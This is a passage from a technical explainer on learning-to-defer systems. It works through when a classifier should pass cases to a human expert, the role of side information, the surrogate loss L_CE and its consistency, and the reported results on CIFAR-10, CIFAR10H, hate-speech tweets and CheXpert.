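On a test set with grades that doctors had agreed on after discussion, individual doctors erred on about 5.5% of photographs and the algorithm on about 4%. The best division of the work reduced this to roughly 3.5%. The doctors had the lower probability of error on only about 5% of the images. Part of the gain came from using the time the algorithm saved doctors to give each remaining photograph more readings. The optimal rule treats the expert's accuracy at x as fixed, so it omits this benefit. Ranking the photographs by the true difference in error did considerably better than ranking by the predicted difference, so much of the possible gain was lost to estimation error.

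Mozannar and Sontag call this approach the confidence method. They accept that it is consistent, but object that the classifier cannot adapt to the expert's strengths and weaknesses. This limitation matters when training is restricted to a limited family of functions.

### The two-group example

The illustration has two groups of cases with two labels each, and the classifier and rejector must both be linear. In the smaller group, a linear boundary separates the labels about as well as any classifier can. The larger group has two clusters, one where separating the labels requires a complicated curved boundary and one where the inputs do not determine the label at all. The expert classifies the whole larger group perfectly, using the curved boundary in the first cluster and side information in the second.

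A classifier trained alone is fitted to reduce its average error over both groups, and the resulting boundary probably doesn't separate the classes in either one. But the expert can take the larger group, so the classifier's errors there would not matter. The classifier should therefore be fitted to the smaller group, with the rejector's boundary running between the groups. This pair matches the optimal system even though both functions are linear.

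In an invented example, the larger group makes up 60% of cases, and the expert is always right on it but only guesses on the smaller group. One cut errs on 25% of the larger group and 35% of the smaller, or 29% overall. Another errs on 50% and 5%, or 32% overall. Separate training picks the first cut because its overall error is lower. Once the expert takes the larger group, the system errs on 0.4 × 35% = 14% of all cases. With the second cut, it would err on 0.4 × 5% = 2%.

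Mozannar and Sontag tested the idea on similar simulated data. In each of 200 trials, they drew two groups of random sizes in ten dimensions, with an expert who used the best possible rule for one of them, and trained on 1,000 cases. Their joint method was on average 6.39 percentage points more accurate than the confidence method, with a 95% interval from 3.71 to 9.06. It also roughly matched a system that was given each case's group. These figures come from the best of three settings of the training loss, which leaves every case the expert got right out of the classifier's training. At the other two settings, even with joint training, the method only matched the confidence method, because the classifier was still trained to fit cases it could have left to the expert.

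### How much separate training can lose

Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, bound the loss from training the classifier and rejector separately when there are two labels. In staged learning, their term for separate training, the designer first picks the classifier with the lowest average error from a family H, then picks the rejector from a family R that minimises the system loss with that classifier fixed. Joint learning picks both at once. They measure the size of a family by its VC dimension d, the largest number of points to which its members can assign every possible combination of two labels. For straight lines in a plane, d is 3.

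Let Δ be the gap in system loss between staged and joint learning, for the worst possible data and expert, when the designer has chosen the best families of given dimensions. They prove that

1/(d(H) + 1) ≤ Δ ≤ d(R)/d(H).

If d(H) is 9, then for any pair of families, some combination of data and expert makes staged learning worse by at least 0.1, or ten percentage points of error. If d(H) is 99 and d(R) is 3, the lower bound is 0.01 and the upper bound is about 0.03. The upper bound is guaranteed only for some pairs of families with those dimensions. When both families are lines in a plane, the upper bound is 1, which doesn't restrict the gap.

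These are worst cases, but an experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, followed the same pattern. The simulated expert was perfect on five classes and guessed on the others. The advantage of joint learning shrank as Charusaie and colleagues enlarged the classifier but not the rejector. They warn that the system can still need the expert's answers, even if a large classifier may not need to know about the expert during its own training.

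Staged learning has an advantage when expert answers are scarce. A hospital may have 10,000 scans with confirmed diagnoses, only 100 of which a particular radiologist has read. Staged learning can train the classifier on all 10,000, while plain joint learning can use only the 100 that the radiologist has read. In the error bounds that Charusaie and colleagues derive, the term for the classifier's complexity depends on the larger number under staged learning and on the smaller one under joint learning. Such terms typically shrink with the square root of the number of cases, so here the term would be about a tenth as large under staged learning. The result assumes that H contains the Bayes-optimal classifier, so the classifier doesn't have to sacrifice one group for another. On CIFAR-10, staged learning did better when the expert had labelled only a small part of the data. Starting the joint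 method from a classifier trained on all the images narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

A designer who can choose which cases the expert reads may need fewer expert answers. Charusaie and colleagues propose keeping a set of candidate predictors of the expert's errors and asking the expert only about inputs on which the candidates disagree. Each answer eliminates some candidates. A surviving candidate then predicts the expert's errors on the remaining data, and joint training proceeds as if the expert had read everything. The number of expert answers needed to reach a system error of ε grows roughly as log(1/ε), compared with about 1/ε² when the cases are chosen at random. The proof assumes that some classifier and rejector in the chosen families together make no errors, and that some candidate predicts the expert's errors perfectly.

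## When the optimal rule stops deferring

A classifier usually improves as its designer collects more data, while the expert's accuracy stays about the same, so the optimal rule defers less often. Mozannar and Sontag saw this on CIFAR-10, where their simulated expert was always right on five of the ten classes and guessed on the rest. Their system deferred 74% of the test images after training on 1,000 images and 29% after training on 50,000, but the rate stayed between 50% and 54% for training sets of 5,000 to 20,000 images. Whether the deferral rate can reach zero depends on how much deferring still reduces the expected loss.

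### The gain from deferring

A classifier that answers every case has an expected loss of E[err_model(X)]. If the optimal rule can also send cases to the expert, the expected loss is E[min(err_model(X), err_expert(X))], because the rule picks the smaller error at each input. The gain from deferring is the difference between the two:

gain = E[err_model(X)] − E[min(err_model(X), err_expert(X))] = E[max(0, err_model(X) − err_expert(X))].

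The last step is easiest to check one input at a time. If the expert's error on an input is smaller than the classifier's, deferring reduces the error by the difference. Otherwise the classifier answers and the error stays the same. The formula holds for any fixed classifier, including a poor one, as long as err_model(x) is its actual error.

The formula follows from the published rule in a few steps, but it is not itself a published theorem. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to it, in a proof that splits the system's loss into the classifier's own loss and a correction at each input that goes to the other party.

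The gain is zero exactly when the classifier has pointwise dominance, which means that its error is no higher than the expert's at every input outside a set of probability zero. Under pointwise dominance, max(0, err_model(x) − err_expert(x)) is zero outside that set, so its average, the gain, is zero. If dominance fails, the classifier's error exceeds the expert's with positive probability. For some positive whole number n, the excess is then at least 1/n with some positive probability q, because otherwise it could be positive only with probability zero. The gain is therefore at least q/n, which is positive.

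Under pointwise dominance, the optimal rule can defer only on ties. From here on, ties go to the classifier, so the rule never defers under pointwise dominance.

### Better on average, worse somewhere

Average superiority is a much weaker condition. It means only that the classifier makes fewer errors than the expert over all cases taken together. The two conditions are related by

E[err_model(X)] − E[err_expert(X)] = E[max(0, err_model(X) − err_expert(X))] − E[max(0, err_expert(X) − err_model(X))].

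The first term on the right is the gain from deferring. The second is how much the system would lose if the expert answered every case that the classifier handles better. If the classifier is better on average, the second term is larger than the first, but the first can still be well above zero.

Deferring can remove every error, even when the expert is less accurate than the classifier overall. Suppose 5% of cases are of a type that the classifier always gets wrong and the expert always gets right. The classifier gets every other case right, while the expert errs on 10% of all cases. The classifier's error rate is half the expert's, yet deferring only the cases of that type leaves no errors. Deferring cannot remove more errors than the classifier makes, so the largest possible gain from any expert approaches zero as the classifier's error rate does.

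An example with three types of case shows how deferral declines as a classifier improves. The expert's error rates stay fixed throughout.

| | Share of cases | Expert's error | Classifier's error, stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 50% | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Type B | 30% | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Type C | 20% | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| All cases | 100% | 0.120 | 0.125 | 0.084 | 0.070 |
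| Deferral rate | | | 50% | 20% | 0% |
| System error | | | 0.090 | 0.074 | 0.070 |
| Gain from deferring | | | 0.035 | 0.010 | 0 |

At stage 1, the classifier and the expert are about equally accurate overall, and the rule defers types B and C. The system error is 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.090, well below the error of either one alone.

By stage 2, the classifier is better on average, with an error rate of 8.4% against the expert's 12.0%. It is now more accurate than the expert on type B but not on type C, so the rule still defers a fifth of all cases. A hospital that compared only the averages would stop using the expert, and its error rate would rise from 7.4% to 8.4%.

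At stage 3, the classifier's error on type C is 0.18, below the expert's 0.20, so deferral ends. Between stages 2 and 3, the classifier's error rate falls by 1.4 percentage points, but the system's falls by only 0.4. The expert was already handling type C, so lowering the classifier's error there from 0.25 to 0.20 leaves the system error unchanged, and only the further drop to 0.18 reduces it.

### What the rejector can tell apart

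In the example, the rejector can recognise all three types, but suppose that at stage 2 it could not distinguish type A from type C. Over these two types combined, the classifier errs on 8.6% of cases and the expert on 12.9%, so the optimal rejector would keep them all. It would also keep type B, and deferral would end with a system error of 0.084, even though the expert is still better on type C. Merging types can never increase the gain, because the expert's advantage on one type offsets a disadvantage on another.

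Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this point in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*. They assume that the rejector estimates the expert's accuracy correctly for each group of cases it can distinguish, though not necessarily for each case. Ties aside, they show that such a rejector achieves the lowest possible loss if and only if its groups separate the cases where the human should answer from the rest.

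They also warn that this requirement could make the human unnecessary, because the finer her expertise is, the finer the rejector's groups have to be, and the more of her knowledge the rejector may contain. That need not happen, as in the example above, where the rejector only has to recognise type C, and recognising the type doesn't reveal the right label.

### The ceiling for an expert who sees only the input

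An expert's advantage at some inputs may be temporary or permanent, depending on where it comes from. Consider first a radiologist who sees the scan x and nothing else. Her answer may vary from day to day, but once the scan is given, it has no further connection with the patient's true condition. The probability that she is right is then

P(M = Y | X = x) = Σ_y η_y(x) · P(M = y | X = x).

Each term multiplies the probability that the label is y by the probability that she names it. Replacing every posterior η_y(x) with the largest one can only increase the sum, and her probabilities of naming the various labels add up to 1. It follows that

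P(M = Y | X = x) ≤ max_y η_y(x) · Σ_y P(M = y | X = x) = max_y η_y(x).

The radiologist's accuracy therefore cannot exceed the largest posterior, however skilled or experienced she is. On scans like the earlier one, where the posterior is 0.7 for healthy and 0.2 for pneumonia, she is right 70% of the time if she always answers "healthy". If she answers "healthy" on 80% of these scans and "pneumonia" on the other 20%, she is right on 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 60% of them.

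A Bayes-optimal classifier achieves the highest possible accuracy at every input, so it is at least as accurate there as any expert without additional information, and the rule has no reason to defer. This inequality also follows from the published rule by a short derivation. Nalisnick and colleagues state without proof that a human needs additional information to outperform the Bayes-optimal classifier.

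Real classifiers are less accurate than the best possible classifier, especially when data are scarce, so an expert who sees only the same scan as the classifier can have lower error on some inputs. The rule is right to defer those inputs, but this reason for deferring disappears as training improves. In Mozannar and Sontag's two-group example, a flexible classifier could learn the curved boundary from enough data, but it could never make up for the expert's side information.

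### Side information as the lasting reason to defer

Side information is common in medicine. Pugnana and colleagues cite research on acute gastrointestinal bleeding, where doctors may consider anticoagulant use when deciding whether to admit a patient. The standard risk score does not include it among its nine variables, so no algorithm trained on those variables alone could learn what doctors infer from anticoagulant use.

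Suppose an input has two possible labels, and the more likely one has a posterior probability of 0.6. The best classifier is right 60% of the time on this input. A doctor who also has the result of a blood test is right 80% of the time, whichever label is true. The optimal rule defers to her, which reduces the chance of error from 0.4 to 0.2. It would still defer with more training data, because no classifier can be right more than 60% of the time from the input alone.

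The formula in the ceiling proof no longer applies to her. The blood test links her answer to the true label even among patients with the same scan. She names the likelier label with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56 and the other with probability 0.44, so the formula gives her an accuracy of 0.6 × 0.56 + 0.4 × 0.44 = 0.512. A rejector that used this figure would keep the case and make twice as many errors. The correct formula, which Mozannar and Sontag use in an appendix, takes her probability of naming each label when that label is true:

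P(M = Y | X = x) = Σ_y η_y(x) · P(M = y | X = x, Y = y) = 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.8.

Nalisnick and colleagues give the first formula alongside the deferral rule, then explain that extra information lets the human beat the Bayes-optimal classifier, which is impossible under that formula. They avoid the problem in their later results on side information by averaging the human's accuracy over the possible values of Z.

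An expert with side information may still not be worth deferring to if she uses it badly. Suppose the doctor mistakes a third of the blood test results for their opposites. Her accuracy is then 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.2 = 0.6, the same as the classifier's. If she misreads any more, the optimal rule stops deferring at this input, even though she knows something that the classifier doesn't.

The hospital could also give the test result to the classifier. The result would then be part of x, and the ceiling would apply again. The best classifier with both the scan and the test would be right 80% of the time, and a doctor with the same information could at most match it. The optimal rule can therefore keep deferring to her only while she has information that the classifier lacks.

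How often that is true varies by task. Nalisnick and colleagues assume that side information gives people a negligible advantage in recognising ordinary photographs, because computer vision systems have surpassed human accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. Higher average accuracy makes their assumption plausible, but people may still do better on some kinds of image.

### Deferral can stop too early

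The rejector doesn't see the side information either, so it must decide from the expert's average accuracy at x. Suppose the doctor is right 90% of the time when a patient brings old medical records and 50% of the time otherwise, while the classifier is right 60% of the time either way. If a fifth of the patients with a given scan bring records, the doctor's average accuracy on that scan is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58. This is below the classifier's 0.60, so the rule keeps all patients with that scan with the classifier, which errs on 40% of them.

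If the rejector's input included whether each patient had brought records, the optimal rule would defer only the patients who had, and the error rate would fall to 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 34%. The classifier has pointwise dominance given the scan alone, even though the doctor is far better on the one patient in five who brings records. The rule can also defer too often. If half of the patients brought records, the doctor's accuracy given the scan alone would be 0.7, and the rule would send her every patient, including the half on whom the classifier is better.

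Nalisnick and colleagues prove that a rejector that uses x alone does as well as one that also uses the side information Z only if, at each input, the expert is either more accurate than the classifier for every value of Z or less accurate for every value of Z. They conclude that better training can't remove the limit that hidden information places on deferral.

In this example, however, a receptionist could easily note whether each patient has such records, and the rule would start deferring again. The rejector doesn't need the records themselves. Whether deferral has ended therefore depends on what the designer includes in x, as well as on how good the classifier and the expert are.

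### When the classifier comes from a limited family

Pointwise dominance means that deferring adds nothing to a particular classifier. If training can choose any function, the optimal system gains nothing from deferring either. If training is restricted to a limited family of functions, however, a different classifier in that family might still benefit from deferring to the expert.

Suppose that the cases fall into two equally common regions, that the expert errs on 10% of cases in each, and that the family contains only two classifiers:

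| | Error in region 1 | Error in region 2 | Error alone | Error with optimal deferral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Specialist | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.06 |

The generalist beats the expert in both regions, so the rule never defers and the system errs on 9% of cases. The specialist is much worse alone, but with it the rule sends all of region 2 to the expert, and the system errs on 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 10% = 6% of cases, a third fewer than with the generalist.

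A designer who trains the classifier first will choose the generalist because it has lower overall error. The designer will then compare it with the expert in each region and find that the expert is never better. Both steps are correct, but as in the two-group example, training the classifier separately makes the system less accurate than it could have been with the expert's help. Here it also leaves the expert with no cases.

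The problem would not arise with an unrestricted family, because the designer could use the specialist's answers in region 1 and the generalist's in region 2, for an error of 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 9% = 5.5% without any deferral. The expert helps in this example only because the family is limited, so a large enough classifier would remove the benefit of deferring unless the expert also had side information.

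### Combining knowledge instead of choosing an answer

Even if no classifier could benefit from deferring, the expert may still know something useful. Deferral uses what the expert knows only by adopting the expert's answer as it stands. Pugnana and colleagues illustrate what this leaves out with a task that has two yes-or-no features and four labels:

| Classifier's feature | Expert's feature | Label |
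|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 |

The classifier might read vital signs, for example, while the doctor learns the patient's history by talking to them. Suppose the four combinations of the two features are equally common. The classifier can narrow the label to two possibilities and then has to guess, so it is right half the time. The same is true of the doctor, using the other feature. Since both are right half the time at every input the rejector can distinguish, no deferral rule can be right more than half the time, although a system that used both features would always be right.

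The classifier and the expert tie in this version, but a small change makes the classifier strictly better. Suppose the expert reads her feature correctly only 90% of the time. To be right, she must read it correctly and also guess the classifier's feature, so her accuracy is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The classifier's accuracy is still 0.5, and it is better than the expert on every kind of case (strict pointwise dominance), so the rule never defers. A system that combines the classifier's feature with her reading would be right 90% of the time, reducing the classifier's errors by four fifths.

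In this task, even her final answer is enough to show how she read her feature. If she answers "2", she must have read it as 0. If the classifier's own feature is also 0, the system can infer from her answer that the label is probably 0, even though the answer itself is certainly wrong.

Pugnana and colleagues propose an alternative called learning to ask, which replaces the expert's answer with that of an enriched model. This model receives both the input and whatever the expert provides. Deferral is the special case in which the enriched model repeats the expert's answer. Without a limit on consultations, the best selector asks the expert wherever the enriched model's expected loss is lower than the classifier's. The gain formula therefore still holds, with the enriched model's error in place of the expert's.

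Asking the expert becomes useless at a different point, only when no possible report would change the most likely label. Asking never increases the error of a Bayes-optimal enriched model, because the model can ignore the report.

### When combining helps

If there are only two labels and the expert gives only a label, combining has almost no advantage over deferral. For a given x, a combined system has four options: always give the first label, always give the second, repeat the expert's answer, or reverse it. The classifier already gives the better of the two fixed labels, and repeating the expert's answer is the same as deferring. Only reversing the expert's answer adds something to deferral, and it is best only if she is wrong more often than the classifier is right. This derivation assumes that both systems make full use of x.

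Experiments by Pugnana and colleagues fit this pattern. The task was to decide whether a patient was healthy, using about 4,400 chest X-rays, each read by at least three physicians. The researchers simulated an expert by drawing answers at random, with probabilities based on how many of the physicians had reported each of four conditions. The enriched model did no better than deferral when it received only the expert's yes-or-no answer, but it was up to about five percentage points more accurate than deferral when it received the share of physicians who had reported each condition.

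Part of that increase may come from having more medical opinions, because the shares pool the views of at least three physicians while the deferral method received a single simulated answer. The synthetic task is a cleaner test. It had four labels, and the classifier and a simulated expert each received a different two of the four features. The jointly trained version of learning to ask was more accurate than deferral at every consultation rate.

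Nalisnick and colleagues also recommend combining the human and the classifier, rather than deferring, when the two have very different information. But their image experiments tested only combination methods, so they do not directly show how much accuracy deferral would lose.

Combining the human's answer with the classifier's output can also go wrong when both draw on the same information. One method that Nalisnick and colleagues examine multiplies the classifier's probability for each label by the human's overall rate of giving her answer when that label is true, then rescales the results to add up to 1. This is correct if the human's answer and the classifier's output are independent once the true label is known. Otherwise, it counts shared evidence twice.

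Suppose a scan has posteriors of 0.6 for healthy and 0.4 for pneumonia, and a radiologist sees only the scan. Over all scans, she correctly identifies 80% of healthy patients and 80% of those with pneumonia. If she answers "pneumonia" on this scan, the method computes 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 for healthy and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 for pneumonia, which gives pneumonia a probability of 0.73. The true probability is still 0.4, because her answer depends only on the scan. The combined system would therefore change the label from healthy, which has a 60% chance of being right, to pneumonia, which has a 40% chance. The optimal deferral rule would leave this case to the classifier.

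Nalisnick and colleagues found signs of this on a set of photographs with 28,997 labels from 145 people. The classifier's best-calibrated setting, in which its stated confidence best matched its accuracy, never gave the best combined predictions. It did give the best combined predictions on a set of skin lesions, where they simulated a human who saw only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location, while the classifier saw only the image.

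### Advice that reopens deferral

A hospital can also improve the expert's answers without changing the deferral rule. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that decide which expert should handle a case and which additional information, if any, to buy for that expert. The system makes both choices before it sees the information. For each expert, the optimal rule finds the information with the lowest expected loss plus fee, counting "no advice" as a free option, and then chooses the expert with the lowest total.

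An expert who would otherwise receive no cases can regain some in this way. At stage 3 of the earlier example, the classifier's error on type C was 0.18 and the expert's was 0.20. Suppose that giving the expert a patient's previous scans lowers her error on type C to 0.12, and that the fee for retrieving them is equivalent to 0.02 errors per case. Her error plus the fee is then 0.14, which is below the classifier's 0.18, so the rule again defers a fifth of all cases. The system's error falls from 7.0% to 5.8%, or to the equivalent of 6.2% with the fee included.

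Better advice doesn't always make the rule defer again. Montreuil and colleagues prove that the option of buying advice lowers the best achievable loss only if it lowers the cost of the best available choice on a set of inputs with positive probability. If the previous scans reduced the expert's error on type A from 0.10 to 0.05, the rule would still send her none of those cases, because the classifier's error on them is 0.02.

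## The first consistent loss for training the rule, 2020

The optimal rule compares the largest posterior with the expert's accuracy at x. A designer knows neither in advance and has only past cases, each with an input, a true label and the expert's answer. Directly minimising the number of system errors on those cases is intractable for most families of functions, as *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) notes, so Mozannar and Sontag looked for a consistent surrogate loss.

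The surrogate that Cortes and colleagues built for a fixed penalty can be adapted to deferral with two labels. It contains a constant that controls how steeply the loss for declining rises, and the right value depends on the penalty c. When an expert takes the declined cases, the expert's error rate at x replaces c, so the constant has to change from input to input. It has to be about 2.4 times as large where the expert errs on 10% of cases as where the expert errs on 40%. The designer would therefore need to know the expert's error rate at every input before training.

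### Deferral as an extra class

Their main proposal avoids this problem by treating "defer" as one more class. With K labels, the system has K + 1 possible actions, and the cost of each action is known for every past case. The task is then cost-sensitive classification, which means choosing the action with the lowest expected cost.

The network gives each action i a score g_i(x), and the softmax function turns the scores into positive outputs that add up to 1:

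q_i(x) = exp(g_i(x)) / Σ_j exp(g_j(x)).

If c(i) is the cost of action i on a particular case and c_max is the cost of the most expensive action on that case, the surrogate is

−Σ_i (c_max − c(i)) · log q_i(x).

The weight on each action is the cost of the worst action minus the cost of that action. Mozannar and Sontag prove that, at the minimum of the loss, each action's output is proportional to its expected weight, so the action with the lowest expected cost has the largest output.

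The earlier patient has a 0.2 chance of pneumonia, a missed pneumonia costs 10 and a false alarm costs 1. The worst action costs 10 if the patient has pneumonia and 1 otherwise, an average of 2.8. The expected costs are 2.0 for answering "healthy", 0.8 for "pneumonia" and 0.44 for deferring, so the expected savings relative to 2.8 are 0.8, 2.0 and 2.36. Dividing each saving by their sum gives outputs of 0.16, 0.39 and 0.46, so the system defers, as the optimal rule requires.

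### The loss and its minimiser

When the costs count errors, naming the true label saves 1 and naming any other label saves nothing. Deferring saves 1 if the expert was right and nothing otherwise. Writing ⊥ for deferral and m for the expert's answer, the surrogate becomes

L_CE = −log q_y(x) − 1{m = y} · log q_⊥(x).

The first term is ordinary cross-entropy, which raises the score for the true label. The second raises the score for deferral, but only on cases the expert got right. On cases the expert got wrong, the system trains like a normal classifier. After training, it defers if the deferral score g_⊥(x) is at least as high as every label's score, and otherwise it predicts the highest-scoring label.

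The loss uses only whether the expert was right, not the expert's stated confidence or which wrong label the expert chose. A designer can use it with an existing network by adding one output and replacing the loss function, which takes almost no extra computation.

To find the minimum, fix an input x and write p for the expert's accuracy there, P(M = Y | X = x). The average loss over cases with this input is

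−Σ_y η_y(x) · log q_y(x) − p · log q_⊥(x).

The posteriors add up to 1, so all the weights together add up to 1 + p. The slope of this expression with respect to the score of an action with weight w is (1 + p) · q − w, where q is the action's output. Setting every slope to zero gives

q_y(x) = η_y(x) / (1 + p) and q_⊥(x) = p / (1 + p).

All the outputs have the same denominator, so the output for deferral is the largest exactly when p is at least the largest posterior, which is the optimal rule. With two labels and an expert who is right 80% of the time, the outputs are:

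| Posteriors | Output for label 1 | Output for label 2 | Output for deferral | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.44 | defer |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.44 | predict label 1 |

L_CE is also convex in the scores, so training a linear model cannot get stuck in a local minimum that isn't global, although training a deep network still can. If the logarithms are in base 2, L_CE is never smaller than the system's error. Whenever the system errs, some other output is at least as large as the true label's, so the true label's output is at most one half and the loss is at least −log₂(1/2) = 1.

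The same construction covers the older problem of rejection. If declining always incurs a loss of c, it saves 1 − c on every case, and the system declines when 1 − c is at least the largest posterior, which is Chow's rule, up to ties, for any number of labels. Mozannar and Sontag present this as the answer to the question Ni and colleagues left open in 2019. They avoided the earlier obstacle by having the rejector compare the deferral score with the label scores instead of checking the sign of a separate score. As described earlier, this change limits linear models to a wedge-shaped region for declining.

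*Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (2022) still described L_CE as the only known consistent loss for learning to defer with more than two labels. In 2026, Mou and colleagues built on L_CE for experts whose accuracy drifts. They kept its two terms but let the deferral score depend on whether the expert's most recent observed answers were right.

### Where a system trained this way stops deferring

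The minimiser reproduces the optimal rule, so it defers on exactly the same inputs. Ties aside, a model trained on enough data will therefore stop deferring to an expert who sees only x, but will still defer to one whose side information keeps p above the largest posterior.

The output for deferral does not fall to zero when the rule stops deferring. If the input determines the label and the expert is right 98% of the time, the outputs are 0.505 for the label and 0.495 for deferral. The system should always predict here, but a small error in the network's outputs would reverse the decision. This would add only two percentage points of error on these cases, but it could greatly increase the expert's workload.

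At the loss's minimum, the expert's accuracy p equals q_⊥ / (1 − q_⊥), where q_⊥ is the output for deferral. The output is therefore not itself an estimate of accuracy, and a value of 0.44 corresponds to an accuracy of about 0.8. In a real network the ratio can exceed 1, a defect that later losses were designed to correct.

### Reweighting the cases the expert gets right

On a case the expert got right, the two terms of L_CE pull in opposite directions. Mozannar and Sontag added a weight α of zero or more to control the balance:

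L_CE^α = −(α · 1{m = y} + 1{m ≠ y}) · log q_y(x) − 1{m = y} · log q_⊥(x).

Setting α = 1 gives L_CE. A smaller α puts less weight on predicting the correct label in cases the expert also got right, so the classifier's training focuses on the expert's mistakes.

The loss is not consistent when α differs from 1. Suppose the posteriors are 0.9 and 0.1 and the expert is right 80% of the time, whichever label is true. The likelier label then has a weight of 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8α), while deferral has a weight of 0.8. At α = 0.5 the label's weight is 0.54, so the system defers and its chance of error doubles from 10% to 20%. It keeps the case only if α is above about 0.86. An α above 1 can make the system keep cases it should defer. With posteriors of 0.7 and 0.3, the same expert should receive the case, but at α = 1.2 the system keeps it.

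A low α can even make the system predict the less likely label. Suppose two labels have posteriors of 0.6 and 0.4, and the expert is right half the time when the first label is true and never when the second is. At α = 0, the weights are 0.3 for the first label, 0.4 for the second and 0.3 for deferral. The system therefore predicts the second label and is wrong in 60% of these cases, compared with 40% if it predicted the first.

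A designer might still want α below 1 when the classifier comes from a limited family and can't fit every case. In the 200 synthetic trials described earlier, setting α = 0 produced the large improvement over the confidence method.

Mozannar and Sontag recommend choosing α by experiment. The designer trains the network with α = 1 on most of the data, then fine-tunes copies of it on the rest, each with a different α between 0 and 10. For each copy, the designer also adjusts how far the deferral score must exceed the label scores before the system defers. The designer keeps the copy with the highest system accuracy on a separate validation set.

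### The CIFAR-10 experiments

The main image experiment used CIFAR-10. A simulated expert was always right on the first k of the ten classes and guessed uniformly among all ten on the rest. The network was deliberately weaker than the best available and reached 90.47% accuracy alone. Mozannar and Sontag compared their loss with the confidence method, with a rejector trained to recognise the expert's k classes, and with a mixture-of-experts loss based on the 2018 objective. The system accuracies, in per cent, were:

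| Method | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 7 | k = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L_CE, α = 1 | 90.41 | 91.47 | 93.40 | 96.49 | 97.70 |
| L_CE, α = 0.5 | 90.92 | 91.94 | 93.66 | 97.11 | 99.00 |
| Confidence method | 90.47 | 90.71 | 92.52 | 95.50 | 98.05 |
| Rejector that recognises the k classes | 89.54 | 89.48 | 90.64 | 95.28 | 98.16 |
| Mixture of experts | 90.40 | 90.40 | 90.40 | 90.40 | 95.09 |

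The consistent version, α = 1, was not the best for any k from 1 to 9, and at k = 1, 8 and 9 it did slightly worse than the confidence method. The inconsistent version with α = 0.5 did better, probably because it suits an expert who is either perfect or guessing. Consistency doesn't guarantee the best result from one network trained on 50,000 images.

The simulated expert also has side information that a real person looking at the same blurred image would lack, because its answer depends on the true class rather than on how the image looks. If an image could equally well show a bird or a cat, no classifier can be right more than half the time, but an expert with k = 5 is always right because both classes are among the first five. Some deferral would therefore remain optimal on ambiguous images even with the best possible classifier.

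In Mozannar and Sontag's conference slides, the first explanation for the gains is that their method needs less data. It trains one network, while the confidence method trains two. With k = 5 and only 2,000 training images, their system was right on 70.12% of test images, compared with 62.33% for the confidence method.

Most of that difference came from how often the systems deferred. The confidence method kept 73% of the images for its classifier, which was right on only 59% of them. The system trained with L_CE kept 36%, and its classifier was right on 72% of those. These figures imply that the expert was right on roughly 70% of the deferred images under both methods, so the confidence method would have gained by deferring more. Its deferral rate hardly changed with the quality of its classifier, staying between 25% and 34% for every training set from 1,000 to 50,000 images. At 50,000,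 the two methods deferred almost equally often.

A harder version used CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The expert was right 94% of the time on the first k classes and guessed on the others. For k between 30 and 90, L_CE was on average 1.6 percentage points more accurate than the confidence method. But at k = 10, both systems were slightly less accurate (78.67% and 78.48%) than the network alone (79.28%). Unlike the optimal rule, a learned rejector can make a system worse than its classifier by deferring to a weak expert on the wrong cases.

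### Human labels, tweets and X-rays

CIFAR10H adds about fifty human labels to each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Mozannar and Sontag simulated an average annotator by drawing one of these labels at random for each image. This annotator was 95.22% accurate overall, ranging from about 91% on deer to about 98% on horses.

They assumed that the expert had labelled only half of the test images. On those 5,000 images, they trained a network to predict whether the expert would be wrong, then used its predictions to fill in the missing expert data for the 50,000 training images. Training with L_CE on the combined data gave a system accuracy of 96.29%. The system classified 51.67% of the images itself instead of deferring (its coverage), and it was right on 99.2% of those.

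The confidence method kept 79.48% of the images and had a system accuracy of 95.09%, slightly below the annotator's own accuracy. Here too, the more accurate system deferred more.

Joint training made little difference to accuracy on a set of 24,783 tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive language or neither. One simulated expert had a 90% chance of knowing a tweet's label, and otherwise guessed, whether or not the tweet was in African-American English. With this expert, the L_CE system was 93.36% accurate and the confidence method was 93.22% accurate. Mozannar and Sontag also measured how much more often each wrongly flagged harmless tweets in African-American English than other harmless tweets. The gap was 0.03 for the expert and 0.23 for the classifier, but 0.29 for the L_CE system and 0.45 for the confidence method. By this measure, both systems were less fair than the classifier alone,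 even though the expert was nearly even-handed.

Mozannar and Sontag tested L_CE with simulated experts on CheXpert, a collection of more than 224,000 chest X-rays. They forced each system to defer a given share of cases and measured how well it ranked patients with a condition above patients without it. When the expert was always right on patients with support devices, such as tubes or pacemakers, and right 70% of the time on the rest, L_CE did better than the confidence method at every deferral rate. When the expert was right 70% of the time on everyone, modelling the expert no longer helped the confidence method, which did no better than a plain threshold on the classifier's confidence. This fits the earlier result that an expert who is equally reliable on every input amounts to a fixed penalty for deferring.

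Mozannar and Sontag also note that the reference standard for this task is what radiologists conclude from the X-ray alone. They infer that a rich enough classifier with enough data could predict the label perfectly and would not need to defer. To create a limit that a richer classifier or more data could not remove, they hid the left part of every image from the classifier. All the methods did worse, and L_CE still performed best.

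### The mixture-of-experts loss

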